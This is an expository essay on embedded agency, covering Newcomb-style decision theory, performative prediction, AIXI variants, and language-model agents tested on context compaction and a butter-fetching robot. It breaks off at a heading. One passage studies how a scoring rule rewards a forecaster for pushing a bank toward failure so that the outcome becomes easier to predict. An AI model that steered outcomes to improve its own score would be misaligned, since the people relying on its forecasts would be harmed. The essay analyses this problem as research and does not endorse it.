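The causal calculation depends on where the robot locates its output. If the output is the movement of its own finger, the robot controls one button. If it is the result of the program, the robot controls both buttons, and even a causal calculation favours giving. The warehouse robot's possible outputs all lay along a single chain of events, but here the chain splits and ends in two rooms.

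Slepnev's post also describes a similar case, Newcomb's problem. One box holds \$1,000. A second box holds \$1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The predictor runs the agent's program to make its forecast, and the universe then runs the program again to determine what the agent takes. An agent that treats only the second run as its choice assumes the second box is already full or empty, so it takes both boxes and gets \$1,000. Slepnev's agent reasons about both runs at once. It proves that taking only the second box leads to \$1,000,000 and taking both leads to \$1,000, so it takes only the second.

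Agents that treat their actions as evidence can make mistakes. In the well-known smoking lesion example, smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking is therefore evidence of cancer, and an evidential agent may refuse to smoke even though refusing does not improve its health. *Troll Bridge* argues that the agent in its example makes the same kind of mistake, because it takes crossing the bridge as a sign that its own logic has failed.

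Near-copies are harder still: Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent's control over a similar agent should fall sharply as the two become less alike, but they don't know how to calculate it. If agents can read each other's code, Löb's theorem can show that they will cooperate without calculating this control, using the same kind of circular argument that costs a single agent \$5. Suppose each agent cooperates if it can prove that both will cooperate. A proof that both cooperate would then make both cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof exists. Critch showed that agents with limited time for proofs can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by this kind of reasoning.

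### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also become true because people believe it. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability $p$ that a bank will fail. If $p$ is below 0.5, depositors leave their money in the bank, and it fails with probability 0.05. Otherwise they rush to withdraw it, and the bank fails with probability 0.95. The true probability is therefore

$$f(p)=\begin{cases}0.05 & \text{if } p<0.5\\ 0.95 & \text{if } p\ge 0.5.\end{cases}$$

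A forecast is self-consistent if $f(p)=p$. Both 0.05 and 0.95 meet this condition, so a newspaper that wants only to be accurate can publish either, and its choice largely determines whether the bank survives.

Now suppose that the government rescues the bank whenever the forecast is 0.5 or higher, and depositors ignore the newspaper. This reverses the probabilities, so the bank fails with probability 0.95 after a low forecast and 0.05 after a high one. No forecast is then correct.

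*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that it made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found that a correct public forecast always exists if people's reactions change continuously with the forecast. On a graph of $f$, an unbroken line from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. The rescued bank has no correct forecast because its line jumps over the diagonal at 0.5. If the government's help increased gradually, so that $f(p)=0.95-0.9p$, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct.

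Randomising can help when the reaction does jump. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can always find forecasts that pass a chosen set of accuracy tests, up to a small error, if each test treats nearly equal forecasts almost alike. For the rescued bank, the newspaper could toss a coin each time and publish either 49.9% or 50%. The bank would fail in 95% of the first cases and 5% of the others, so a reader who rounded both forecasts to 50% would find that the bank failed half the time. (Reflective oracles also randomise where no fixed answer would be consistent.)

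A forecast can pass such tests without being informative. Suppose depositors trust the newspaper so completely that the bank fails with exactly the published probability. A forecast of 50% is then calibrated, but readers learn as little as possible from it about whether the bank will fail. A forecast of either 0% or 100% would be right every time. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass every test of this kind and still have the largest possible average error.

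### Rewarding accurate forecasts

When a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, a designer can encourage honesty by subtracting from the forecaster's score the squared difference between its forecast probability of failure and the outcome, counted as 1 for failure and 0 for survival. The forecaster then does best on average by reporting its true belief. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this generally stops working when the forecast affects the outcome.

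For example, suppose a bank fails with probability $f(p)=0.3+0.5p$. The only self-consistent forecast is 60%. Its average penalty is

$$0.6\times(1-0.6)^2+0.4\times(0-0.6)^2=0.24.$$

If the forecaster says 100% instead, the probability of failure rises by 20 percentage points to 80%, and the average penalty falls to 0.2. Exaggerating improves its score because it makes the outcome easier to predict. The forecaster therefore scores better by making the bank more likely to fail, although its reward includes no bonus for the bank failing.

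For questions with two possible answers, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designer likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly people react. No scoring rule can do this for questions with three or more possible answers. Even with two answers, the stakes vary enormously with the probability, so a forecaster might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds but only a few cents near one half.

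Another approach is to train the forecaster to match the outcomes that followed its previous forecast, without rewarding it for changing them. If it begins at 100%, it observes that banks fail 80% of the time and moves to 80%. Failures then fall to 70%, so it moves to 70%, then 65%, and approaches the honest 60%. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) proves that repeated retraining of this kind settles if the world reacts weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions. Retraining on the rescued bank would never settle, because the forecast would alternate between 5% and 95%.

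When several forecasts are self-consistent, the forecaster's starting point may determine which one it reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a bank run with self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. A forecaster that started at 59% and repeatedly corrected itself would drift down to 10%, while one that started at 61% would drift up to 90%.

A predictor can bring about an outcome without intending to, or even having a detailed model of itself. Forum writers debated this after Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a prediction machine. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, considered a machine that models itself only roughly, as it might any other object. A follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, argues that even this machine could make self-fulfilling forecasts if it believed that highly accurate predictors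 exist. For instance, it might expect such a predictor to forecast a bank's failure, therefore expect the bank to fail, and publish that forecast itself. A machine that deliberately solved for self-consistent forecasts would have more control over the outcome, because it would need some rule for choosing between them.

### Forecasts for each possible action

The newspaper could avoid the problem of the rescued bank by publishing two forecasts, a 5% chance of failure if the government steps in and a 95% chance if it doesn't. Both are correct whatever the government decides. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that such forecasts work if the forecast can influence the outcome only through the action it is conditional on. If depositors also read the newspaper and withdraw their money, a correct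 pair of forecasts may no longer exist.

An agent that compares its own actions needs forecasts of this kind, and they raise the same difficulty as the \$10 bill. If the government always rescues the bank, nobody ever observes what happens without a rescue. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish forecasts that are correct for actions people might take from forecasts that are also correct for actions of probability zero. If a newspaper said that a sound bank would certainly fail without help, the government would rescue the bank, and the newspaper's record would contain no mistake. The government could check such forecasts by withholding help at random from one bank in a hundred, but some of those banks might fail.

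## Agents that learn about their own actions as part of the world

AIXI takes its past actions as given and looks for programs that explain the percepts that followed. Wyeth recalls once thinking that an easy way to embed such an agent in its world was to have it look for programs that explain its actions too. Its history would then be a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts, and every hypothesis would have to account for the whole sequence.

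Meulemans and colleagues call a hypothesis a universe when it describes the agent as well as its surroundings. A universe can include facts that AIXI's candidate worlds leave out, such as that radiation sometimes makes the agent drop things, or that a copy of the agent is working next door. Using universes as hypotheses is difficult because the agent then has to predict the results of its own reasoning.

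### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter give the name joint AIXI to the most direct version of this idea. It applies Solomonoff's simplicity-weighted mixture to the whole sequence. Let $h$ be the history so far, $w_i$ the initial weight of hypothesis $\nu_i$, and $\nu_i(h,a)$ the probability that this hypothesis gives to the history followed by action $a$. Joint AIXI then expects percept $e$ after action $a$ with probability

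$$P(e\mid h,a)=\sum_i w_i(h,a)\,\nu_i(e\mid h,a),\qquad w_i(h,a)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h,a)}.$$

A hypothesis gains weight if it predicts the agent's actions well, including the action the agent is now considering. Like AIXI, joint AIXI plans to the end of its life and assumes it will take the best action at every later step.

Suppose a robot has two equally likely hypotheses about a drum it has never lifted. In one, its program makes it lift the drum with probability 0.9, and the drum is light, so lifting earns 10 points. In the other, its program makes it lift with probability 0.1, and the drum is too heavy, so lifting earns nothing. AIXI would value lifting at 5 points. Joint AIXI treats lifting as evidence for the hypothesis that made it more likely, so the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and lifting is worth 9 points. This is a form of evidential decision theory. It makes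 sense if an engineer who had already weighed the drum wrote the robot's program.

Predicting actions also changes Christiano's argument about the computer in a box. AIXI gives his Model 2, which ignores the agent's record of its choices, no credit for predicting the signals on the output wire, but joint AIXI would. If joint AIXI considers an action that Model 2 rules out, Model 2 loses all its weight, because the action would prove it wrong. The agent therefore wouldn't conclude that its choices have no effect. It would judge the action by the hypotheses that allow it, which might be ones in which a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits.

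### An environment that copies each action

Wyeth and Hutter analysed joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. A person would notice this pattern within a few steps, and AIXI would learn it quickly. But they prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's total error in predicting the rewards grows without limit.

Joint AIXI's guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions and percepts, not the percepts alone. Suppose one hypothesis, with a starting probability of 1/1,024, is that each action is a coin toss and the environment copies it. After 1,000 steps, this hypothesis has an error of 1,000 bits, all from the actions, so joint AIXI's total error can be at most 1,010 bits. If joint AIXI has predicted the actions a little better than a coin toss, with an error of 900 bits, the guarantee still allows it 110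 bits of error on the rewards. AIXI doesn't have to predict the actions, so if its copying hypothesis had the same starting probability, its error on the rewards could never exceed 10 bits.

Normalising the mixture removes this particular failure. Like AIXI's, the mixture's probabilities for what comes next can add up to less than one, and normalising rescales them so that they add up to one. If the mixture gives 0.6 to a reward of 1 and 0.1 to a reward of 0, the normalised version divides both by 0.7, which gives about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised mixture learns to predict the percepts of any deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. They suspect that the result doesn't extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is still open.

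Neither theorem settles how joint AIXI would behave, because both are about actions that an adversary might have chosen. Wyeth and Hutter considered this worst case because joint AIXI's actions come from a calculation that none of its hypotheses can carry out, which makes it hard to prove anything more specific about them. The sequences that cause the failure are uncomputable. If joint AIXI output 1 at every step, for example, it would easily learn to predict the resulting endless row of ones. Nobody has proved whether joint AIXI ever produces a sequence that causes the failure.

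The positive theorem is also limited, because it guarantees accurate predictions only for actions the agent actually takes. An agent could predict the results of those actions perfectly and still be wrong about a better action it never tries.

### A question about the program that asks it

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed bringing an agent and its hypotheses to the same level by giving them all access to a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Each question has the form "Is the probability that this program returns 1 greater than $p$?"

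The following program asks the oracle about itself and does the opposite of what the answer suggests:

```python
def contrary():
    if oracle(my_source_code, 0.5):
        return 0
    return 1
```

If the oracle answers "yes" with probability $r$, the program returns 1 with probability $1-r$. If $r$ were below one half, the program would return 1 more than half the time, so the right answer would always be "yes" and $r$ would have to be 1. If $r$ were above one half, the right answer would always be "no" and $r$ would have to be 0. Only $r=\tfrac12$ is consistent. The program then returns 1 exactly half the time, and the rules allow the oracle to answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. If the threshold were 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer "yes" 70% of the time.

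The predictor in Wani and colleagues' photon experiment had to forecast a single outcome, but a reflective oracle only has to be right about a probability. The contrary program can therefore do the opposite of every answer the oracle gives without making any of those answers false.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) gives the exact rule. Let $\lambda(1)$ and $\lambda(0)$ be the probabilities that a program returns 1 or 0 after a certain history. There must be a number $q$ with

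$$\lambda(1)\le q\le 1-\lambda(0),$$

such that the oracle always answers "yes" if $p<q$ and always answers "no" if $p>q$. It may randomise if $p=q$, and each question gets a fresh random answer.

For a program that always finishes, $q$ is the probability that it returns 1. But if a program returns 1 with probability 0.2, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, $q$ can be any number from 0.2 to 0.5. The oracle in effect divides the remaining 0.3 between the two outputs, and the program does not determine how.

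An agent can find $q$ by repeated halving. It asks whether the probability is above 0.5, then above 0.25 or 0.75, and so on. Ten questions narrow the answer to within about 0.001. The agent doesn't need to run a simulation, so it avoids the endless regress of simulating itself simulating itself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that a computer can approximate at least one reflective oracle. The computer's guesses get closer and closer to the oracle's answers, but it can't compute how close they are at any moment.

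### Reflective AIXI

Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose candidate worlds are programs with access to a reflective oracle. It can itself run as such a program, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain it. This gives it the realizability that AIXI lacks.

The benefit is clearest in games. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each player tried to choose by simulating the other, neither simulation would finish. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about that set. The players get each other's probabilities from the oracle instead of by simulation.

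An agent with accurate beliefs may still play badly if it explores too little to learn what it needs. The main result of *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* therefore concerns agents that use Thompson sampling. Such an agent picks one world at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that world for a while, and then picks again. If all the players do this, the probability that each is playing close to its best reply approaches one, even if they don't know the rules of the game at first.

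These results require all players to use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues concede is hard to justify for real agents. The assumption is more reasonable for a single agent, which can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment.

Reflective AIXI is uncertain about its environment, including any other agents in it, but not about its own future choices. It plans as far ahead as AIXI does and assumes it will take the best action at each step. A robot that planned this way would still keep returning to the radioactive room.

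### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023. It is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment, and it has a separate set of hypotheses for each. Its environment model $\xi$ predicts percepts, and its self-model $\zeta$ predicts actions.

Self-AIXI plans only one step ahead. For each available action, it estimates the total reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate:

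$$a^*=\arg\max_a Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a).$$

A chess player does something similar if she compares two moves by asking how well she usually plays from the kind of position each leads to. Her forecast reflects the skill she has acquired, even though she doesn't work out every later move. As Self-AIXI improves its choices, its self-model learns to predict the improved choices, and its next estimates use those predictions. Some practical game-playing programs also work this way, by training a network to imitate the results of their own search.

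For this to work, the self-model must be able to learn what Self-AIXI does, so its hypotheses must include Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and colleagues assumed this without giving an example of such a set of hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues gave one, using policies that can consult a reflective oracle.

Meulemans and colleagues don't consider Self-AIXI a fully embedded agent, because it updates its model of its own actions separately from its model of the environment. If it learns that it tends to cooperate, it changes its predictions about its own actions but not about those of an identical agent.

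### Self-reflective AIXI

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth combines the earlier designs into self-reflective AIXI. Like joint AIXI, it has a single set of hypotheses about actions and percepts together. It uses a reflective oracle, so it can learn to predict its own behaviour. It is uncertain about its environment, its own policy and any connection between them, and it plans one step ahead.

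This design handles the radioactive room without the extra calculations that hardened AIXI needs. The robot learns to predict its own failures there, so it sweeps the corridor instead.

Self-reflective AIXI doesn't handle every kind of action corruption in the same way. Suppose a fault always swaps two buttons, so that choosing the left one presses the right one. Hardened AIXI could learn to choose the opposite button from the one it wants pressed. Self-reflective AIXI compares the results of the presses that actually occur, so it would keep choosing the button it wants pressed, and the other one would be pressed instead. Wyeth finds this acceptable because a decision theory is supposed to determine which action is best when the agent controls its actions.

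Self-reflective AIXI also avoids dividing by zero if it reads its own source code, because its mixture includes so many hypotheses that no finite history has a probability of exactly zero. Even a single hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this. But the probability of an action may become extremely small, and the agent's view of that action then depends on hypotheses with almost no support. Wyeth lists what happens in such cases as an open question.

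Combining the two sets of hypotheses mainly affects what the agent believes at first and how much evidence it needs to change its mind. Wyeth argues that with a reflective oracle, each kind of mixture contains the other as one of its hypotheses, so the probabilities they give to any history differ by at most a constant factor. Self-AIXI can come close to learning that its actions and its surroundings are connected, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that they aren't.

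### Sink or swim

An agent that predicts its own behaviour can also distrust itself for no good reason. Wyeth gives an example suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on one island wants to reach another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink.

Say that reaching the other island is worth 10 points, staying ashore is worth nothing and drowning costs 100. Let $s$ be the probability that the agent would swim after jumping in, according to its self-model. The value of jumping is then

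$$10s-100(1-s),$$

which is above zero only if $s$ is greater than about 0.91. If the agent is 90% sure that it would swim, jumping is worth −1, so it stays ashore. Had it jumped, it would have compared swimming with sinking and chosen to swim. But it never jumps, so it never gets any evidence about what it would do in the water.

AIXI and reflective AIXI would jump immediately. They choose the second action in advance, so they assign probability one to swimming and value the jump at 10. They also go back into the radioactive room because of the same confidence, which is mistaken there. A one-step planner's doubts are justified in that room but not on the island, and the agent can't always find out which situation it is in without taking the risk.

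Planning two steps ahead would solve this example, because the agent would choose both the jump and the first stroke. But if the crossing took ten strokes, the agent would still have to trust itself to make the other nine. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of steps, there is a computable environment and a measure of simplicity for which an agent that plans that far ahead never learns to make the best choices, even though the true universe is among its hypotheses. The theorem also applies to Self-AIXI. It depends on an unfavourable measure of simplicity, so it doesn't show that such agents usually fail.

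Catt and colleagues had tried to rule out such cases with a technical condition, which requires, roughly, that an unusual action not lead the agent into situations where its self-model is much less accurate than usual. They conjectured that all reasonable sets of hypotheses meet this condition, but the theorem disproves this. Wyeth objects that the condition nearly assumes what they wanted to prove. In the island example, meeting the condition would amount to knowing that you will swim before you have ever been in the water.

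### The self-trust theorem

Wyeth tried to replace this condition with a clearer one. The idea was that an agent which is nearly certain that it will keep choosing well, one step at a time, should do nearly as well as an agent that plans everything in advance. The 2025 post states this as a theorem for deterministic environments. Let $\psi$ be the true environment, $\pi_S$ the agent's actual policy, and $\psi^{\pi_S}$ the probabilities of the histories that the two produce together. The theorem's condition is that the agent's beliefs $\xi$ satisfy

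$$\xi\ge(1-\delta)\,\psi^{\pi_S}$$

for some small $\delta$. If so, the agent's policy was supposed to be nearly optimal.

Wyeth has since noted on the post that "this theorem is currently broken". The proof assumed that the agent would judge the actions it doesn't take about as accurately as those it does, but it can badly underestimate the ones it doesn't take. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

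The island example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent's policy is to stay ashore, and it is 99.9% sure that it follows this policy. It assigns nearly all its probability to histories in which it never jumps. To predict what would happen if it jumped, it rules out those histories and relies on the remaining 0.1%. If that 0.1% consists of hypotheses in which it jumps and then sinks, the agent expects to drown. It therefore stays ashore, which confirms what it believed about itself. Reducing the 0.1% to one in a million wouldn't help, because the agent would still base its prediction only on those hypotheses.

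Wyeth suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might repair the theorem. Judging by their titles, none of the later posts on Wyeth's list, which runs to mid-August 2026, presents a repair.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), from another group, reaches a similar goal by changing the agent. It has Self-AIXI act at random in a small fraction $\tau$ of its steps, and proves that this version eventually becomes nearly optimal without the disputed condition. If $\tau$ is 1% and there are two actions, the agent on the island jumps about once in 200 steps even if it thinks jumping is a bad idea. After jumping, it will almost certainly swim, and its self-model can learn from this.

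The remedy has the usual dangers of random exploration. The agent also acts at random in the water, so on 0.5% of its visits it would choose to sink. With the numbers above, jumping is still worth about 9.45 points on average, but if drowning is permanent, the agent may not survive long enough to earn that average. The proof also assumes that the agent explores, so it doesn't show that self-trust alone is enough.

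### The reflective universal inductor

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Meulemans and colleagues at Google published in November 2025, develops joint prediction into a general theory of agents that live among other agents. A reflective oracle answers questions about any particular program, but the paper introduces an oracle that answers questions about a single predictor: "Given this history, does the predictor give the next bit a probability greater than $p$ of being 1?" The predictor, called the reflective universal inductor, is a weighted mixture of all the universes that programs with access to the same oracle can generate, subject to a limit on how often they consult it.

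The definition is circular because the oracle's answers depend on the mixture, the mixture depends on what the programs do, and the programs consult the oracle. Meulemans and colleagues prove that at least one consistent solution exists for each suitable choice of weights, but they don't know whether there is only one.

This predictor treats programs that never finish more naturally than a reflective oracle does. In the earlier example, where a program runs forever with probability 0.3, that probability counts towards neither output, as in Solomonoff's original method. But the design has two restrictions. All the agents that use the oracle must start with the same weights, while a reflective oracle can serve agents with different ones. A program must also fix a maximum number of questions before it begins to consult the oracle about its next bit, so an agent can't plan over an infinite future,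 although it can plan further ahead and more precisely over time. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with such a growing horizon eventually come close to the best policy according to their own beliefs, which removes the failure they found for fixed horizons.

It also makes the agent overconfident, as AIXI is. For the steps it plans, the agent assumes it will take whichever action is best, and it uses its self-model only for later steps. If the robot with the drums planned 50 steps ahead, it would expect every lift in those steps to succeed, whatever its history showed. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off between trusting oneself and allowing for corruption is unavoidable.

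Meulemans and colleagues are mainly interested in what joint prediction does to an agent's beliefs about others. Suppose it takes 5,000 bits to describe a robot's program and 8,000 bits to describe an environment that contains its twin. Separate descriptions would take 13,000 bits. But the twin's program is already part of the environment's description, so a description of the whole universe can reuse it and might need only 8,020 bits. Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity between a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ by roughly this saving:

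$$K(\pi)+K(\nu)-K(\lambda)=5{,}000+8{,}000-8{,}020=4{,}980\text{ bits}.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest description, and $\lambda$ is the universe that contains both. A simplicity prior gives a universe with such a twin about $2^{4980}$ times the weight it would have if the robot and its surroundings were unrelated. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior links policies and environments in this way, whichever programming language defines simplicity.

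An agent with these beliefs may therefore treat its own choice in the twins' game of giving or keeping as strong evidence about its twin's choice, and so give. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. As on the island, the beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes.

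### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, published in 2021, drops the assumption that the agent has a special position outside the world. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent can hold a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case the set allows. The agent can therefore have a hypothesis that describes only part of the world, without needing a complete account of a universe larger than itself. In the physicalist version, hypotheses describe the physical world and the results of computations together, and the agent uses them to work out which programs the world is running, including its own. Wyeth finds infra-Bayesianism increasingly promising as an approach to limited computing power, because it aims at algorithms with provable guarantees and doesn't have to assign a probability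 to every unfinished calculation. However, Wyeth cautions that a more capable system might discover better algorithms than its designers did, so a theory of today's algorithms might not describe it.

### Channels and computing limits

Designs based on AIXI still begin with a fixed list of actions and percepts. Joint prediction removes the assumption that actions come from outside the world, but someone still has to decide which physical event to record as the action. An agent can learn about a side channel, such as the delay before the price-negotiating program refuses an offer, only if the channel's effects appear somewhere in the recorded sequence.

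None of these agents has to limit its computing either. The reflective universal inductor's limit on questions doesn't restrict how long a program can run, and nobody can build the oracle. Wyeth separates the problems of embedded agency that come from limited computing power from those that don't, such as corruption, and studies the second kind. This makes the theory manageable, but every agent inside a universe with limited computing power must also be limited, so the theory of an unlimited agent may be, in Wyeth's phrase, a "theory of nothing". One could treat the unlimited agent as the limit of ever more powerful agents, but the result might depend on whether the agent's computing power or its environment's grows faster.

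None of these designs, therefore, helps the delivery robot decide when to stop searching and leave. The table compares them. "Embedded AIXI" is the agent that uses the reflective universal inductor and plans further ahead over time.

| Design | Unknown channels | Action corruption | Self-prediction | Computing limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | Not addressed | Plans as though it will control every later action | Tries to predict its actions, with no guarantee of success | Not addressed |
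| Reflective AIXI | Not addressed | Plans as though it will control every later action | Can model agents like itself, but plans its own actions | Not addressed |
| Self-AIXI | Not addressed | Can learn to expect its own errors | Separate self-model; may distrust itself without reason | Not addressed |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Not addressed | Can learn to expect its own errors, but doesn't correct for swapped actions | One model of itself and the world; may distrust itself without reason | Not addressed |
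| Embedded AIXI | Not addressed | Expects errors only beyond the steps it plans | One model of itself and the world; relies on it less as its plans get longer | Limits questions to the oracle, but not computing time |

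## What language-model agents know about their own inputs, outputs and budgets

Self-AIXI and related agents are purely theoretical. The agents people use today are mostly language models connected to ordinary software. A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding a program that sends it text and carries out the commands in its replies.

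### Where the agent ends

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The program surrounding the model, called the runtime or harness, writes the request into the model's context window, the limited amount of text that the model can read at once. The model replies with a command to open a file. If the runtime permits the command, it opens the file and adds the contents to the context. The model then reads the context again and writes its next command. This repeats until the model reports that the job is finished or the runtime stops it.

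| Part | What it does | What the model can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Predicts the next token | Nothing directly; it has only what its training and its context tell it about itself |
| Context window | Holds the text that the model reads | The text, but not what used to be there |
| Runtime | Builds the context, checks permissions, retries and stops | Only what the runtime writes into the context |
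| Tools | Search the web, run code or move a robot | Their descriptions and the results they return |
| Token budget | Limits how much the model may read and write | Only what the runtime reports |
| Hardware | Runs the model | Neither speed nor power use, unless a tool reports them |

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "Cartesian agency" for this arrangement, in which the Cartesian boundary separates a learned model from an engineered runtime. The runtime contains the rules for stopping, retrying and storing memories, and the model learns about them only if the runtime describes them in the model's input. People can tell that they are tired without being told, because signals about the body constantly reach the brain, but a language model would need a written message to get comparable information about itself.

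This boundary protects the model much less than AIXI's does, because a language-model agent keeps most of its working memory in the context, which the runtime can rewrite, rather than on a private tape like AIXI's. The agent can also be wrong about its outputs. If it writes a command to send an email and the runtime blocks the command without reporting an error, the agent may continue as though the email had been sent.

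Language models have even less information about the hardware they run on. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of a model writing 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 20 on a home computer and 8 over the internet. Nothing in the prompt indicates which of these applies.

An agent can lack a fact because nobody supplied it, or because the agent's design leaves no way to represent it. AIXI has the second problem, since no percept can make it consider a world that contains AIXI. A language model can at least state such facts, and if asked whether its processor uses electricity, it will answer yes. Supplying the missing fact can help show which problem an agent has. If the agent then behaves correctly, it could represent the fact all along. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because the agent may be able to represent the fact but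 still not use it.

### An agent that denied losing part of its memory

When a long conversation fills the context window, many runtimes replace the older text with a summary, which is called compaction. Waites (2026) describes a test of one such system in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, a guest post on the mathematics blog The n-Category Café. A second program tracks the agent's token use. When usage passes a threshold, this program pauses the agent, has a language model summarise a copy of its context, replaces the original with the summary and lets the agent continue.

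Waites set the compaction threshold to zero, so a single message triggered compaction. According to the logs, the summariser read 3,404 tokens and wrote 541. Waites then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction. It correctly explained what compaction was but said it had not happened yet. When Waites asked whether its context contained a summary, the agent said yes and described the summary accurately. But when asked how the summary had got there, it said the system had provided it at the start of the conversation as a kind of briefing.

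Compaction happens between the agent's turns. To notice it, the agent would have to remember a time before the summary existed, and compaction removes that memory. Waites compares this to asking people whether they experienced being asleep. They can see that they are in bed and that time has passed, but they didn't observe the change. Orseau and Ring's environment has a similar effect because it deletes steps from an agent's memory without leaving a contradiction.

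Waites's agent had more information than theirs, though. It knew what compaction was and could see a labelled summary, so it could have worked out what had probably happened. Its explanation was wrong but not absurd, since a runtime could also supply a summary at the start of a conversation.

The proposed fix is to include with each message the current time, how full the agent's context is, and how many times compaction has occurred. When Waites added the compaction count, the same model with the same prompts reported one compaction. This was one conversation with a model Waites doesn't name, and the agent only had to repeat a number it was given. The result is good evidence that the agent could represent the fact. The test didn't address the harder question of whether the agent would also rely less on its older memories, as Waites hopes.

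A compaction count also can't restore what the summary left out. In Waites's example, a user tells a chatbot about a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. The summaries omit the gambling problem but keep the talk about sport, so the chatbot has no reason to refuse when the user asks for betting tips. Waites proposes letting the user or the agent "pin" important text, which the runtime then copies word for word into each new context.

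### A robot that could not dock

In a robot, the runtime connects the model to motors and a battery. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in practical jobs, tested language models on a small wheeled robot. The robot had a camera, a laser scanner and a tray but no arms. The model could drive, turn, take photographs, read a map, send messages, check the battery and return to the charging dock.

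Sharrock and colleagues tested the models on fetching butter in an office, both as a whole job and as five smaller tasks. Each model tried each of the six tasks five times. Three people who didn't know the tasks or the office layout did the same, controlling the robot through a web page with the same tools.

| Controller | Finding the packages | Noticing that the customer had moved | Whole job | Average of six tasks |
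|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 20% | 0% | 40% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Humans | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

These models date from 2025, and five attempts per task is a small sample. Most failures involved reading maps and understanding people, but some involved the robot's own body. During testing, a model tried to drive the robot down a flight of stairs. It began to avoid stairs after the researchers told it that it was a wheeled robot, so it had lacked only that information. But telling it was not always enough. A model could not reliably tell stairs from ramps in a photograph, and once, while moving closer to photograph some stairs and warn people about them, it drove clumsily and went over the edge.

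The best-known incident happened earlier, while the researchers were still developing the test. The robot's battery was running low and the charging dock had stopped working. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, was controlling the robot and received the same instruction to dock after every reply. At first it tried to dock, got a timeout error, checked the battery, found it at 19% and not charging, and suggested that a person look at the dock. After more than twenty rounds, it was writing pages of jokes, including a mock therapy session and a musical about docking.

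This case resembles that of the robot that empties its battery by thinking, but it had different causes. This robot had a battery reading, so it did not have the first of the three gaps that can leave such a robot stranded. The published excerpts repeat the figure of 19%, along with a reading of 14.11 volts and a current of 0.91 amps leaving the battery. Claude also runs on remote servers, so its writing used none of the robot's charge directly, but it did take time. At those readings, the robot was drawing about 13 watts, so each minute it waited for a reply used about 0.2 Wh.

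Claude's first suggestion, to get help from a person, was probably the best one available. Claude could not repair the dock, and the repeated instruction came from outside the model. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the breakdown in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt, but produced nothing like the earlier monologue.

### Forecasting token use

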